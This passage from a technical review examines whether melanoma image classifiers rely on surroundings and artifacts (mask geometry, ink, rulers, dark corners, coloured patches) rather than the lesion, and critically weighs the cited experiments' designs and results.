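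The comparison is best set aside. The result that needs explaining is that the AUC was 0.711 and not 0.5.

### What a black cover gives away

Blacking out a lesion leaves its outline visible, and the outline alone can help a model predict the diagnosis. Balasubramanian and Feizi discuss a similar problem with a mask shaped like the sunglasses it covers. A rectangular mask hides the outline, but its size and proportions still depend on the lesion.

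*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage and gives a formula for it. Let *C* be the diagnosis, *M* the mask and *x*′ the covered image. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) measures how much knowing *A* reduces the uncertainty about *B*. Then:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′)

The left side is all the information the covered image gives about the diagnosis. The first term on the right, which the experimenter wants to measure, is what the visible pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. The second term is what the mask gives by itself. The third subtracts any of the mask's information about the diagnosis that can't be recovered from the covered image. A flat black cover makes the mask visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all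 of the mask's information.

The large box was supposed to solve this by giving every lesion the same cover, but it did so only for lesions that fit inside 250 by 250 pixels. Bissoto and colleagues left larger boxes at their original size, so a box bigger than 250 by 250 marked an especially large lesion. They also centred each box on its lesion, so when a lesion was near the edge of the frame, part of the box fell outside the picture and revealed the lesion's position.

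### How far size alone can go

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how well this leak predicts melanoma. They combined the ISIC 2019 and 2020 collections, outlined the lesions with software and set aside 10,426 images for testing. Without using a network, they took the share of the frame that each lesion filled as its melanoma score. They did the same for the bounding box and for a box covering at least 70% of the image.

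| Score | AUC on ISIC 2019–2020 | AUC on images from Modena |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion area | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Bounding-box area | 0.715 | 0.692 |
| Large-box area | 0.622 | 0.652 |

Even with the large box, the model predicts the diagnosis better than chance. At a single cut-off chosen on separate images, it detects 40% of the ISIC melanomas and wrongly flags 17% of the other lesions.

The second column makes the objection much stronger. It comes from 25,849 images that the University Hospital of Modena collected between 2003 and 2019. Rulers appear in 7% of them, ink in 1.9% and coloured patches in none. The link between size and melanoma is barely weaker in these images, which suggests that it isn't a quirk of ISIC. Melanomas' size, irregular shapes and vague borders also make them hard to fit in the frame with room to spare, which helps explain the link. A network could therefore do better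 than chance on hidden lesions without using rulers, ink marks or traces of the camera.

Bolelli and colleagues conclude that the claims of strong bias in ISIC rest on an "inconsistent experimental analysis". They add that they can't conclude ISIC is free of bias.

They also trained networks on only the software-drawn outlines, as black-and-white shapes. EfficientNet-B3 reached an AUC of 0.802 and ResNet-152 reached 0.850, well above the 0.722 for area alone. At the new hospital, in Modena, the same networks scored 0.703 and 0.688, about the same as area. Whatever the networks had learned from the outlines beyond size didn't carry over there.

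Accuracy can be misleading in experiments with outlines. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) trained networks on outlines from HAM10000 with four different settings. All four had the same accuracy, 80.88%, compared with 82.2% for whole images. About four fifths of the lesions in HAM10000 are benign, so the most likely explanation is that these networks called every lesion benign. Bolelli and colleagues' outline-only EfficientNet had an accuracy of 91.5% at a threshold of 0.5 but detected only 6.6% of melanomas. At a threshold of 0.06, it detected 85.4% of melanomas and correctly classified 53.5% of the other lesions as not melanoma.

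### Removing the ABCDE features one at a time

The main experiment of Bolelli and colleagues removes the features that doctors check while leaving the rest of the lesion visible. They trained and tested both networks on each altered version:

- To remove *asymmetry*, they rotated the image at random around the lesion's centre and mirrored one quarter over the other three.
- To hide the *border*, they drew a thick black line over it.
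- To remove *colour*, they converted the image to shades of grey. The outline-only images were a more extreme version of this step.
- To remove differences in *diameter*, they cropped or padded each image until the lesion filled 80% of it.

They skipped evolution, because few images come with a follow-up. The table gives the AUC for each version.

| Removed | EfficientNet-B3, ISIC | EfficientNet-B3, Modena | ResNet-152, ISIC | ResNet-152, Modena |
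|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.967 | 0.798 | 0.957 | 0.787 |
| Asymmetry | 0.945 | 0.769 | 0.919 | 0.734 |
| Border | 0.961 | 0.790 | 0.946 | 0.756 |
| Colour | 0.956 | 0.767 | 0.942 | 0.686 |
| Everything but the outline | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.850 | 0.688 |
| Differences in diameter | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.955 | 0.766 |

On ISIC, removing any one feature hardly affects performance. Bolelli and colleagues think the remaining features make up for the missing one, and that networks learn the features doctors use. The last row supports their view more than they point out. Making a small lesion fill 80% of the image crops away most of its surroundings, and the AUC on ISIC hardly changed. A network can evidently do very well on this collection with little of the surrounding skin in the picture. However, the cropping also enlarged the lesions, and the extra detail may have made up for any loss from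 removing the surroundings.

The other rows provide less evidence about the surroundings. Greyscale images and images with a hidden border still contain every ruler and dark corner, so a network could have fallen back on those as easily as on the lesion's other features. Bolelli and colleagues accept that they can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. They also use saliency maps, but warn that readers can interpret these subjectively.

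Both networks also did much worse in Modena, where the AUC on unaltered images fell from 0.967 to 0.798 for EfficientNet and from 0.957 to 0.787 for ResNet. Different cameras, patients and kinds of lesion could all contribute, and so could a shortcut in the combined ISIC collection. Melanomas make up 17.8% of ISIC 2019 but only 1.8% of ISIC 2020. A rule that calls every 2019 image a melanoma and every 2020 image something else would have a sensitivity of about 88%, a specificity of about 61% and an AUC of about 0.75. Any visible difference between the two years' images would therefore help a network on the ISIC test but not in Modena. Nobody has shown that these networks used such a difference, but an AUC of 0.967 on the ISIC test isn't evidence that a network judged only the lesion.

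ResNet's results without colour support the same conclusion. Its score fell by 0.015 on ISIC, so other information in the images almost fully made up for the missing colour. In Modena its score fell by 0.101, so that information was much less useful there.

### Averaging out the surroundings

A 2020 experiment can largely settle the dispute over size, although Bolelli and colleagues don't cite it. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their 2019 hidden-lesion tests with the same network, settings and splits. They also covered the surroundings with the average training image, for both training and testing.

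In the two box versions, every image then consists of a black rectangle on an identical background. Apart from random crops, rotations and hue shifts, which are unrelated to the diagnosis, the images differ only in the rectangle's size, proportions and position. Any AUC above 0.5 must therefore come from the geometry of the box. The blacked-out version also preserves the lesion's outline.

| Version | ISIC, real surroundings | ISIC, averaged | Atlas, real surroundings | Atlas, averaged |
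|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Bounding box | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Large box | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

Bolelli and colleagues were right that the covers leak information about the diagnosis. With the bounding box on ISIC, the network's AUC was 0.271 above chance, and the box's geometry alone accounts for 0.170 of that. With the large box, geometry accounts for 0.098 of 0.211. The large box's geometry-only AUC of 0.598 is close to the 0.622 that Bolelli and colleagues calculated from box area, even though they used different images and no network.

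But size doesn't explain everything. The real surroundings add 0.101 with the bounding box and 0.113 with the large box, far more than the variation between runs. The large box gives the cleaner estimate because it fills 70% of the image, so parts of the lesion that the mask missed rarely show outside it. A tighter cover can leave those parts visible.

The surroundings add less on the Atlas than on ISIC. The gain is 0.041 with the bounding box, which is within the variation between runs, and 0.074 with the large box, which exceeds it. Geometry works at least as well on the Atlas as on ISIC. Both results would be expected if lesion size is a fairly general cue and some of what the network learned from the surroundings is specific to ISIC. The comparison is inexact because the Atlas masks come from software and the networks tested on the Atlas had more training images.

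These differences show what the surroundings add once the box is known. They do not strictly divide the AUC into two parts, because the box and the surroundings may share some information. The amount of training data also matters. Each ISIC network trained on about 1,800 images. The outline-only networks of Bolelli and colleagues trained on 46,379 and had AUCs of 0.80 or more, compared with 0.727 for Bissoto and colleagues. A larger training set might raise the figure for geometry, the figure for the surroundings, or both.

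Neither group ran the cleaner experiment of putting the same box in the same place in every image and leaving out images whose lesions don't fit inside it. The mask would then be identical for every diagnosis, so any AUC above 0.5 would have to come from the surroundings.

### Is size a fair cue?

If most of the bounding-box result comes from size, it matters whether a classifier should use size. Doctors use size, but they measure it in millimetres. A photograph shows only how much of the frame the lesion fills, which also depends on the zoom and the cropping. Bissoto and colleagues note that no guideline keeps sizes comparable between images. Bolelli and colleagues add that few images contain a ruler and that a mole running past the edge of the frame isn't necessarily large.

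The box can even carry information about artifacts. Bissoto and colleagues compared the internal features that a network computes for each image to find the most similar images. A network trained on boxes with averaged surroundings grouped images that had contained coloured patches, although the averaging had erased the patches. The researchers attributed this to the box's position in the frame. Patches are more common beside benign lesions in ISIC, so if a patch affects how the doctor frames the picture, the position of the box becomes a weak clue to the diagnosis.

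The Modena figures suggest that the share of the frame that a lesion fills is a fairly reliable cue, at least across these collections. It would not be reliable in a clinic that zooms in until every lesion fills the frame.

### Networks trained on whole images

As Sourget and colleagues point out, the 2019 paper tested each network only on the kind of image it had trained on. The ABCDE experiments did the same. The scores therefore show what information the altered images contain, not how much of it a network trained on whole images would use. Asare's brain-scan experiments showed how much the information in an image can differ from the information a network uses.

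The 2020 feature comparison gives some direct evidence that the two kinds of network differ. The networks trained on boxes grouped images by the size and position of the lesion, and never placed large lesions among small ones. The network trained on whole images mixed sizes, positions and artifacts within a group. It seemed to respond to any oval outline, whether it came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on interpreting a few hand-picked examples. Bissoto and colleagues then softened their position, concluding in their 2020 workshop talk that ordinary models are less biased than people had thought, but still biased.

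Models trained on whole images also perform better than models trained on only the lesion or only the background, as Jin and Ghassemi (2025) report in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*. The network may be combining information from both areas, but the gain could also come from the border between them, which either kind of cropping damages.

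## Do ordinarily trained models change their answer when only the surroundings change?

The hidden-lesion experiments did not show how an ordinarily trained classifier responds when images are changed only at test time. Attia and Mukherjee tested this most directly. When they repainted the skin around a lesion, their classifier changed its answer about one time in five. However, their masks were poor, and some of the changed answers probably came from damage to the lesions.

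### The same lesion on six skin tones

Attia and Mukherjee fine-tuned EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000. They held back 342 images for testing, half of them melanomas, and no lesion appeared in both sets. The network classified 84.8% of the unaltered test images correctly, with an AUC of 0.912.

They then placed each of 150 lesions on synthetic skin in six tones, one for each level of the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to describe skin from very light (always burns) to deeply pigmented (never burns). The predicted label flipped in 19.8% of the 900 combinations of lesion and tone. For the average lesion, the predicted probability of melanoma varied by 0.250 across the tones.

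In one example, darkening only the background raised the predicted melanoma probability of a non-melanoma lesion from 0.46 to 0.90. The starting value was so close to 0.5 that a small rise would also have changed the label, but this rise increased the odds of melanoma more than tenfold, from about 0.85 to 9. Attia and Mukherjee picked the lesion as an illustration, so the average range of 0.250 is a better guide to the usual effect.

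They also gave each of the 342 test images one new background and repeated the training with five random seeds. Average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.5%, or 28 more wrong answers per run. Guessing would give 50% on this set, so the network lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The drop had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs, so a single trained network can lose noticeably more or less accuracy than the average.

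If the 19.8% flip rate also applied to these 342 images, about 14% of the answers would have gone from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right.

### How much of the lesions did the swap repaint?

Attia and Mukherjee made the masks from the network's own saliency maps. They averaged two maps, kept the 40% of pixels with the highest scores, and removed the outer 20% of the frame and an area in the upper right where HAM10000 images often have a ruler. They then kept the largest connected region and widened it by a few pixels.

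On average, these masks and dermatologists' outlines shared only 42% of their combined area. That number alone doesn't reveal what went wrong, because very different masks can produce it:

- A mask with the same area as the lesion would share 59% of it. The swap would repaint the other 41% of the lesion and keep an equal area of original skin.
- A mask containing the whole lesion would be 2.4 times as large. The lesion would be intact, but the original skin left around it would cover more area than the lesion.
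- A mask entirely inside the lesion would leave 58% of the lesion to be repainted.

The widening step makes large masks more likely, as Attia and Mukherjee point out, but removing the outer part of the frame makes the masks of large lesions smaller, so any part of a lesion that extends into that area gets painted over. Melanomas tend to fill more of the frame than moles, so this probably damaged them more. Their masks did match the dermatologists' outlines slightly less well (mean Dice score 0.545, compared with 0.576 for other lesions). A melanoma that has lost its irregular edge may look more like a mole, so even a model that used only the lesion could reasonably change its answer.

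Building the mask from saliency maps could also make the model look better than it is, because the mask may keep the hair or ink stroke that the model relied on.

The comparison between tones is more reliable than the fall in accuracy, because all six versions of a lesion used the same mask and so kept exactly the same original pixels. The range of 0.250 must therefore come from the colour of the repainted area. But the comparison still doesn't fully separate the lesion from its surroundings. Where the mask cut into a lesion, the missing part became pale in one version and dark brown in another, which changed the lesion's apparent shape. Dark skin also reduces the contrast at the edge of a brown lesion.

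The synthetic skin may have disturbed the network because it was unfamiliar. A model that Attia and Mukherjee retrained on repainted images flipped on only 5.4% of the combinations, but this doesn't show whether unfamiliar skin was the cause, because retraining made both the synthetic skin and the faulty masks familiar. Another of their models, trained on images with recoloured lesions and untouched surroundings, is more informative. Its accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 79.2% on the swapped test images, so unfamiliar skin and bad masks don't always cause a large drop in accuracy. But this was a single run on a different selection of training images, and training on recoloured lesions may have helped the model handle partly repainted ones.

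The network probably did respond to the surroundings, since its output changed so much between tones. But 19.8% is not a good estimate of how often it would change its answer if the lesion stayed intact. The figure also comes from one network design, one collection and a training set of only 1,548 images.

### A cleaner version of the swap

Expert masks would fix the largest problem, and they already exist. Attia and Mukherjee had dermatologists' outlines for 2,332 images but used them only to evaluate their own masks. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (Donde, 2026) describes HAM10000 masks that were generated by a network and corrected by hand by a dermatologist. A tester could run the swap on the same 150 lesions, once with the poor masks and once with expert masks. The difference between the two flip rates would show how much the poor masks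 had distorted the result.

Even good masks can differ enough to change a classifier's accuracy. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification via Image Segmentation* (Maron, Hekler and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on ISIC lesions that software had cut out of their surroundings. On the PH2 collection, their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 86.4% with the software's masks and 76.1% with a dermatologist's, probably because the classifiers had adapted to the way the software drew outlines. An ordinary model hasn't trained on cut-out lesions, so it may be less sensitive to the choice of mask.

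An equal-area control would show how much of the flip rate comes from repainting most of the frame. If repainting a lesion-sized patch of skin flipped 3% of labels and repainting only the lesion flipped 30%, the model would depend far more on the lesion than on an equal area of skin. If the two rates were close, the model would be relying on the lesion much less than it should.

Repainting the surroundings in the patient's own skin tone would also help. Flips could then come from the synthetic texture or the loss of hair and rulers, but would be unlikely to come from skin colour. Attia and Mukherjee give one flip rate for all six tones, so the rate for the patient's own tone can't be separated out from their result.

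A statistically significant response to an edited image is weak evidence by itself. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, used an image generator to strengthen or weaken features doctors look for, such as pigmentation. More pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020. But they also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, from which a network can learn nothing about melanoma, and found significant responses in those too.

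The size of a response also has to be measured against how much the classifier's scores usually vary. In raw scores, the largest response of the first shuffled-label classifier was only 2.3% of the typical figure for the melanoma classifiers, but its scores also hardly varied between ordinary images. When Rahman and colleagues divided each classifier's response by the usual spread of its scores, the figure rose to 47%. By a similar measure, the melanoma classifiers' response to pigmentation was about four times that of the full set of shuffled-label classifiers, so that finding still held. A background swap needs the same comparison, because if a network trained on shuffled labels responded just as strongly to new skin, the response would not be evidence of a learned shortcut.

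### Noise and cropping around the lesion

No published study appears to have blurred only the surroundings of dermoscopy images, or changed only their brightness. Researchers have covered or removed the surroundings in test images, but the main experiments also changed the lesion's size or resolution.

NoiseCrop, from *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022), comes closest to a test that only covers the lesion's surroundings. It replaces every pixel outside the lesion with random colours, then crops and enlarges the image so the lesion fills as much of the frame as possible. The researchers applied it only to test images.

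They first built a deliberately misleading task by splitting ISIC 2019 so that several artifacts were correlated with melanoma in the training set and with benign lesions in the test set. For dark corners, the correlation with melanoma was 0.36 in training and −0.44 in testing. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an AUC of only 0.58 on the unaltered test images, and the same network scored above 0.72 with NoiseCrop.

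The unfamiliarity of random noise can't easily explain an improvement. Most likely, the network had learned useful features of the lesion, but the surroundings were overriding them. Cropping may also have contributed, since it removed differences in lesion size and showed the lesion in more detail. Because the training set was built to encourage shortcuts, the result shows what ordinary training can lead to, but not how strongly a model trained on the usual ISIC images depends on the surroundings.

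NoiseCrop lowered performance when the split was less biased, and it did badly on three of four external collections. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the models had been using other, unlisted cues in the surroundings. They think the noise itself is unlikely to have caused the poor results, because NoiseCrop had worked well on ISIC 2019. That argument is weak, because removing the artifacts in the misleading task could have helped more than the noise hurt. On a collection without such misleading artifacts, the noise would still hurt performance, but there would be no benefit to offset it.

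Maron and colleagues tried a gentler change, cropping each test image just enough to remove any dark corners. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ordinary images from either HAM10000 or ISIC 2017 and tested them before and after cropping on PH2, where most images have dark corners. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training images | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, cropped | Specificity, original | Specificity, cropped |
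|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 30.9% | 65.8% |
| ISIC 2017 | 82.0% | 67.5% | 85.4% | 89.4% |

Both kinds of classifier predicted melanoma less often after the cropping, as they would if they had learned to associate dark corners with melanoma. The HAM10000 classifiers had been calling most moles melanomas, and cropping corrected many of these errors. The main effect on the ISIC classifiers was that they missed melanomas they had previously caught, which suggests the corners had been helping them get the right answer, possibly for the wrong reason. Maron and colleagues consider the link with dark corners likely but unproven, because cropping also changes the resolution, distorts the image and may cut off part of a lesion.

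In their 2020 experiment, Bissoto and colleagues averaged out the surroundings in both the training and test images but left the lesions visible, which lowered the AUC on ISIC by 4.8 points. The surroundings therefore helped even when the network had the whole lesion to learn from, but most of its performance didn't depend on them. A model trained on ordinary images could lose more if only the test images were changed, because it would have had no chance to adapt.

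Two smaller demonstrations provide little further evidence. *LIMEcraft* (2021) presents a tool for editing an image by hand and checking how the prediction changes. In its example, which uses a photograph of one mole, removing hair made no drastic difference. Changing the skin colour, the lesion's shape and its rotation together had a large effect, so the example can't show whether skin colour mattered. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested OpenFlamingo-4B, a general model that answers questions about pictures, not a dermoscopy classifier. The model gave generated images of lesions on plain skin a higher probability of being malignant than generated images of lesions on the face, neck or scalp, but the lesions themselves may also have differed between the sets.

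### Why corrupting the whole image doesn't answer the question

Many more studies blur, brighten or add noise to the entire photograph. These tests help predict how well a classifier will perform on images from a poor camera, but they can't show which part of the image it depends on. The hypothetical accuracies below illustrate why.

| Test images | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
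| Original | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Only the lesion blurred | 72% | 84% | 84% |
| Only the surroundings blurred | 84% | 72% | 84% |
| Everything blurred | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Model A needs a sharp lesion, Model B needs sharp surroundings, and Model C fails only when both are blurred. Blurring the whole image causes the same 12-point drop in all three. Two effects can also cancel out. If brightening the lesion lowers the melanoma score and brightening the surrounding skin raises it by the same amount, brightening the whole image will not change the score.

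Moayeri and colleagues added noise to the object and the background separately. In pictures of ships and birds, models were often more sensitive to noise in the background than in the object. Adding noise to the whole picture would have hidden that difference.

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is the best-known recent benchmark of this kind. It covers 12 medical image collections, including DermaMNIST, a small-format version of HAM10000. It alters the skin images with several kinds of blur and noise, changes in brightness and contrast, compression, black corners and printed characters, each at five strengths. The choice of alterations drew on a 2021 dermoscopy benchmark, in which all four networks tested were susceptible to such changes.

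Across the 12 collections, average balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% to 56.2% for ResNet-50 and from 78.9% to 72.0% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. These averages include X-rays and blood cells, so they don't show how much accuracy fell on skin lesions. Black corners and printed characters come closest to changing only the surroundings, but the published results don't report their effect on skin images separately.

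On DermaMNIST, a smaller network, ResNet-18, had an AUC of 0.781 on corrupted skin images after ordinary training. When Di Salvo and colleagues included the same kinds of corruption in training, the AUC rose to 0.944. The corrupted images must therefore still have contained most of the information needed for a diagnosis, and much of the original weakness came from the corruption being unfamiliar. This would be true whether the useful information was in the lesion or outside it.

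Ramella and Serino (2026) found a similar pattern in *Susceptibility of Skin Lesion CNN Classifiers to Increasing Gaussian Noise*. They added random noise to a balanced set of ISIC 2018 images and compared four convolutional networks. Performance fell most when the test images were noisier than the training images, and fell less when the noise levels matched.

### A red tint on the lesion and the skin

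In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) report a result that appears to show strong reliance on background colour. They studied WhyLesion-CLIP, a skin-lesion version of CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with text. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal summary of each ISIC 2019 image, then split that summary into thousands of components, each of which tends to respond to one visual pattern. One of the components that most influenced the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red hue, which they interpreted as a background artifact.

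Dreyer and colleagues made the images redder to test whether the classifier wrongly treated redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They took these results as confirmation that it did.

The test doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum of 1, so it recoloured the lesion as well as the skin. It may have changed the lesion more. A dark brown pixel with a red value of 0.4 rises to 0.8, while a pale skin pixel at 0.8 can rise only to 1. The classifier responds to redness, but the experiment can't show whether redness in the skin, in the lesion or in both caused the change. The distinction matters because some melanomas are red or pink, and Dreyer and colleagues accept that redness in the lesion itself can be a valid sign of melanoma.

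The 20.6-point fall on melanomas also exaggerates how much diagnostic ability the classifier lost. Balanced accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, because the classifier got many more of the other lesions right. The tint mostly pushed its answers towards "not melanoma". This would still be dangerous in a clinic, since the classifier would miss twice as many melanomas, but moving the threshold might recover many of them.

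Lesion masks would make this a proper test of the surroundings. The tester would tint only the area outside the mask, then only the area inside it, adjusting the strength so that both areas changed by the same average amount. If tinting the outside caused most of the missed melanomas, the classifier would be using the background, as Dreyer and colleagues suppose.

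## Which objects and marks around the lesion mislead classifiers?

To show which object around a lesion changed the prediction, a tester has to add or remove one object and leave the rest of the picture alone. Repainting or tinting everything around the lesion can't show this. Some single-object tests have produced much larger effects than repainting the skin did. Pen marks and some rulers made commercial networks call most moles melanomas, and a coloured sticker made a research network miss most cancers.

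### Pen marks on the same lesions

Surgeons often mark skin with gentian violet, a purple dye. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas in 2018, with and without the dye. They also made a third set by cropping the dye out of the pictures by hand. The network they tested was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopy images.

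| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink on the skin | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 moles when they were unmarked and 58 when they had ink beside them. With ink, it also caught the one melanoma it had missed. The ink raised scores in general but mostly preserved their ranking, so the AUC fell much less than the specificity. If every lesion had ink beside it, a higher threshold would correct many of the errors. In a clinic that marks only some lesions, a marked mole could still score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

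The ink was real, so traces of digital editing can't explain the result. Two photographs of the same lesion may differ slightly in focus or pressure, but those differences are unlikely to have caused the 41 extra false alarms.

The cropped images are harder to interpret. They produced only 3 false alarms, far fewer than the ink-free photographs, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed other surroundings and made the lesion larger in the frame, and either change could have reduced the false alarms.

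Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, but their experiment didn't test this explanation. *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a later paper, reports that changes to training can reduce the biases from ink and rulers to a reasonable degree.

### Purple dots and a general-purpose model

A 2026 experiment found a similar response in a model not built for dermatology. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek and colleagues studied OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, which answers questions about pictures. They gave it ordinary clinical photographs instead of dermoscopy images and asked whether each lesion was benign or malignant.

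They first searched for cues without deciding in advance what to look for:

1. A separate image-and-text model scored how well each of about 20,000 words fitted each photograph.
2. For each word, a regression found the direction *v* in OpenFlamingo's internal activity that best predicted those scores.
3. The researchers calculated how quickly *S*, the log-probability of the answer "malignant", rose along that direction. This is the average of ∇*S*·*v* over the photographs.

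Two of the words that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin). The photographs that best matched the directions for these words mostly showed blue or purple pen marks. The words therefore described the cue poorly, and the researchers had to look at the photographs to identify it.

Janizek and colleagues drew purple and blue dots on computer-generated images of plain skin. On dark skin, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" whether or not the prompt included example photographs with their diagnoses. On light skin, they did so only when the prompt had no examples. The researchers suggest that pen marks may have been distributed differently across skin types in the example photographs.

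A model's reliance on ink can change with the prompt even when its weights stay the same, so a tester who tried only one prompt could miss it. However, a purple dot on plain skin may look like a small lesion, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly ink would affect the answer for a photographed melanoma. Drawing dots in other colours would help show whether the model responds to surgical ink or to any dark spot. OpenFlamingo also dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

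### Rulers from six manufacturers

Rulers can have an even larger effect than ink, depending on the ruler. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, on the resulting set of 910 images, which included the originals.

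Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars significantly lowered specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. With each of those four, the network wrongly flagged at least 60 of the 107 moles, up from 13, and with the worst bar it flagged all of them. Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7%, so the network missed at least one melanoma even with the bar that made it flag every mole.

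Two of the scale bars also lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. An AUC of 0.520 is close to guessing. The ink had mostly shifted the scores upwards, but this scale bar almost destroyed the ranking, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

All six bars were added digitally, but two of them didn't significantly reduce specificity. Pasting in a ruler could disturb even a network that had never learned anything about rulers, but the large differences between the bars must come from what they looked like or where they were. Most likely, the training images contained some of these designs, or similar ones, mainly beside melanomas. An unfamiliar bar could also resemble a pattern that the network associates with melanoma.

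Results from a test with one ruler may not apply to other rulers, so a clinic would need to test the scale bar that its own equipment adds.

### Dark corners

In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) added small, medium or large dark corners to copies of 233 images that had none, 60 of malignant lesions and 173 of benign ones. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro on the originals and the copies, 932 images in all. Large corners significantly reduced its specificity, according to a summary by JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos.

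The design keeps the lesion and camera the same, which Maron and colleagues' cropping experiment could not do. But large dark corners also hide skin, so the lesion fills more of the visible area. If the network uses apparent size, it may raise the melanoma score because the lesion looks larger rather than because the corners are dark.

In *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), Pewton and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. The network had high sensitivity but poor specificity, which they attribute to a tendency to classify images with dark corners as melanoma. When they added synthetic dark corners, specificity and precision (the share of melanoma predictions that are correct) improved.

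They also found signs that the corners contain information that people cannot see. A region that looks uniformly black may still have small differences in pixel values, which they suggest a network might use. If so, painting the corners a single shade of black removes more than the visible shape. Dark edges can also come from something other than the lens. In the journal version, Pewton, Cassidy and Kendrick (2024) illustrate how the area around an ear can turn black because of the camera's focus and exposure. The label "dark corner" can therefore cover different physical causes, each related differently to the diagnosis.

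### Coloured patches that hide cancers

Ink, rulers and dark corners mainly cause false alarms. Coloured patches can cause missed cancers, a more dangerous error, because a network may learn to treat them as a sign that a lesion is harmless. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 21,804 images from the ISIC archive. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

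They trained only the final layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network, to separate benign from malignant lesions, and kept its ImageNet features fixed. They classified an image as malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy exceeded 0.4.

The first experiment removed patches from benign test images by inpainting, in which a second network filled the gaps with artificial skin. The researchers trained that network only on images without patches. They also widened the mask around each patch, because a leftover coloured rim could lead the network to rebuild the patch.

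In the second experiment, the researchers cut patches out of benign images and pasted them beside cancers. They excluded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of 492. Finally, they removed the patches from the training images, retrained the classifier and repeated both tests. The table shows the share of images that each classifier got right.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Retrained without patches |
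|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions with their own patches | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same lesions, patches removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Cancers without patches | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same cancers, patches added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Adding a patch made the ordinary classifier miss about 250 cancers, more than three quarters of those it had caught without the patch. The average predicted probability of malignancy fell by about 0.4. Removing a patch had a smaller effect, but it raised the predicted probability for 99.7% of the benign images, by 0.268 on average.

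Two controls make this result convincing. First, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas in images that had never contained a patch. This made the classifier slightly more likely to label the images benign, whereas removing a patch made it more likely to label an image malignant, so the artificial skin can't explain the main result. Second, they inpainted the areas that the added patches had covered. The large drops in probability disappeared, so the patches had caused them, rather than the loss of the skin underneath.

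The retrained classifier still missed many more cancers when a patch was present. Its sensitivity fell by 33 percentage points, compared with 70 for the ordinary classifier. The retrained classifier had learned from images without patches, so it couldn't have learned to associate them with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues think its predictions became unreliable because the patches were so unfamiliar. Any experiment that adds an object could therefore find a large effect even if the classifier hasn't learned the shortcut being tested. Subtracting the 33 points from the 70 wouldn't isolate the shortcut's effect, though, because patches were familiar to the ordinary classifier.

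The patches also made the ordinary classifier's test results look better. Its specificity was 75.0% on the full test set but 53.7% on benign lesions without patches. Nearly half of the benign images had a patch, and the classifier classified almost all of those correctly.

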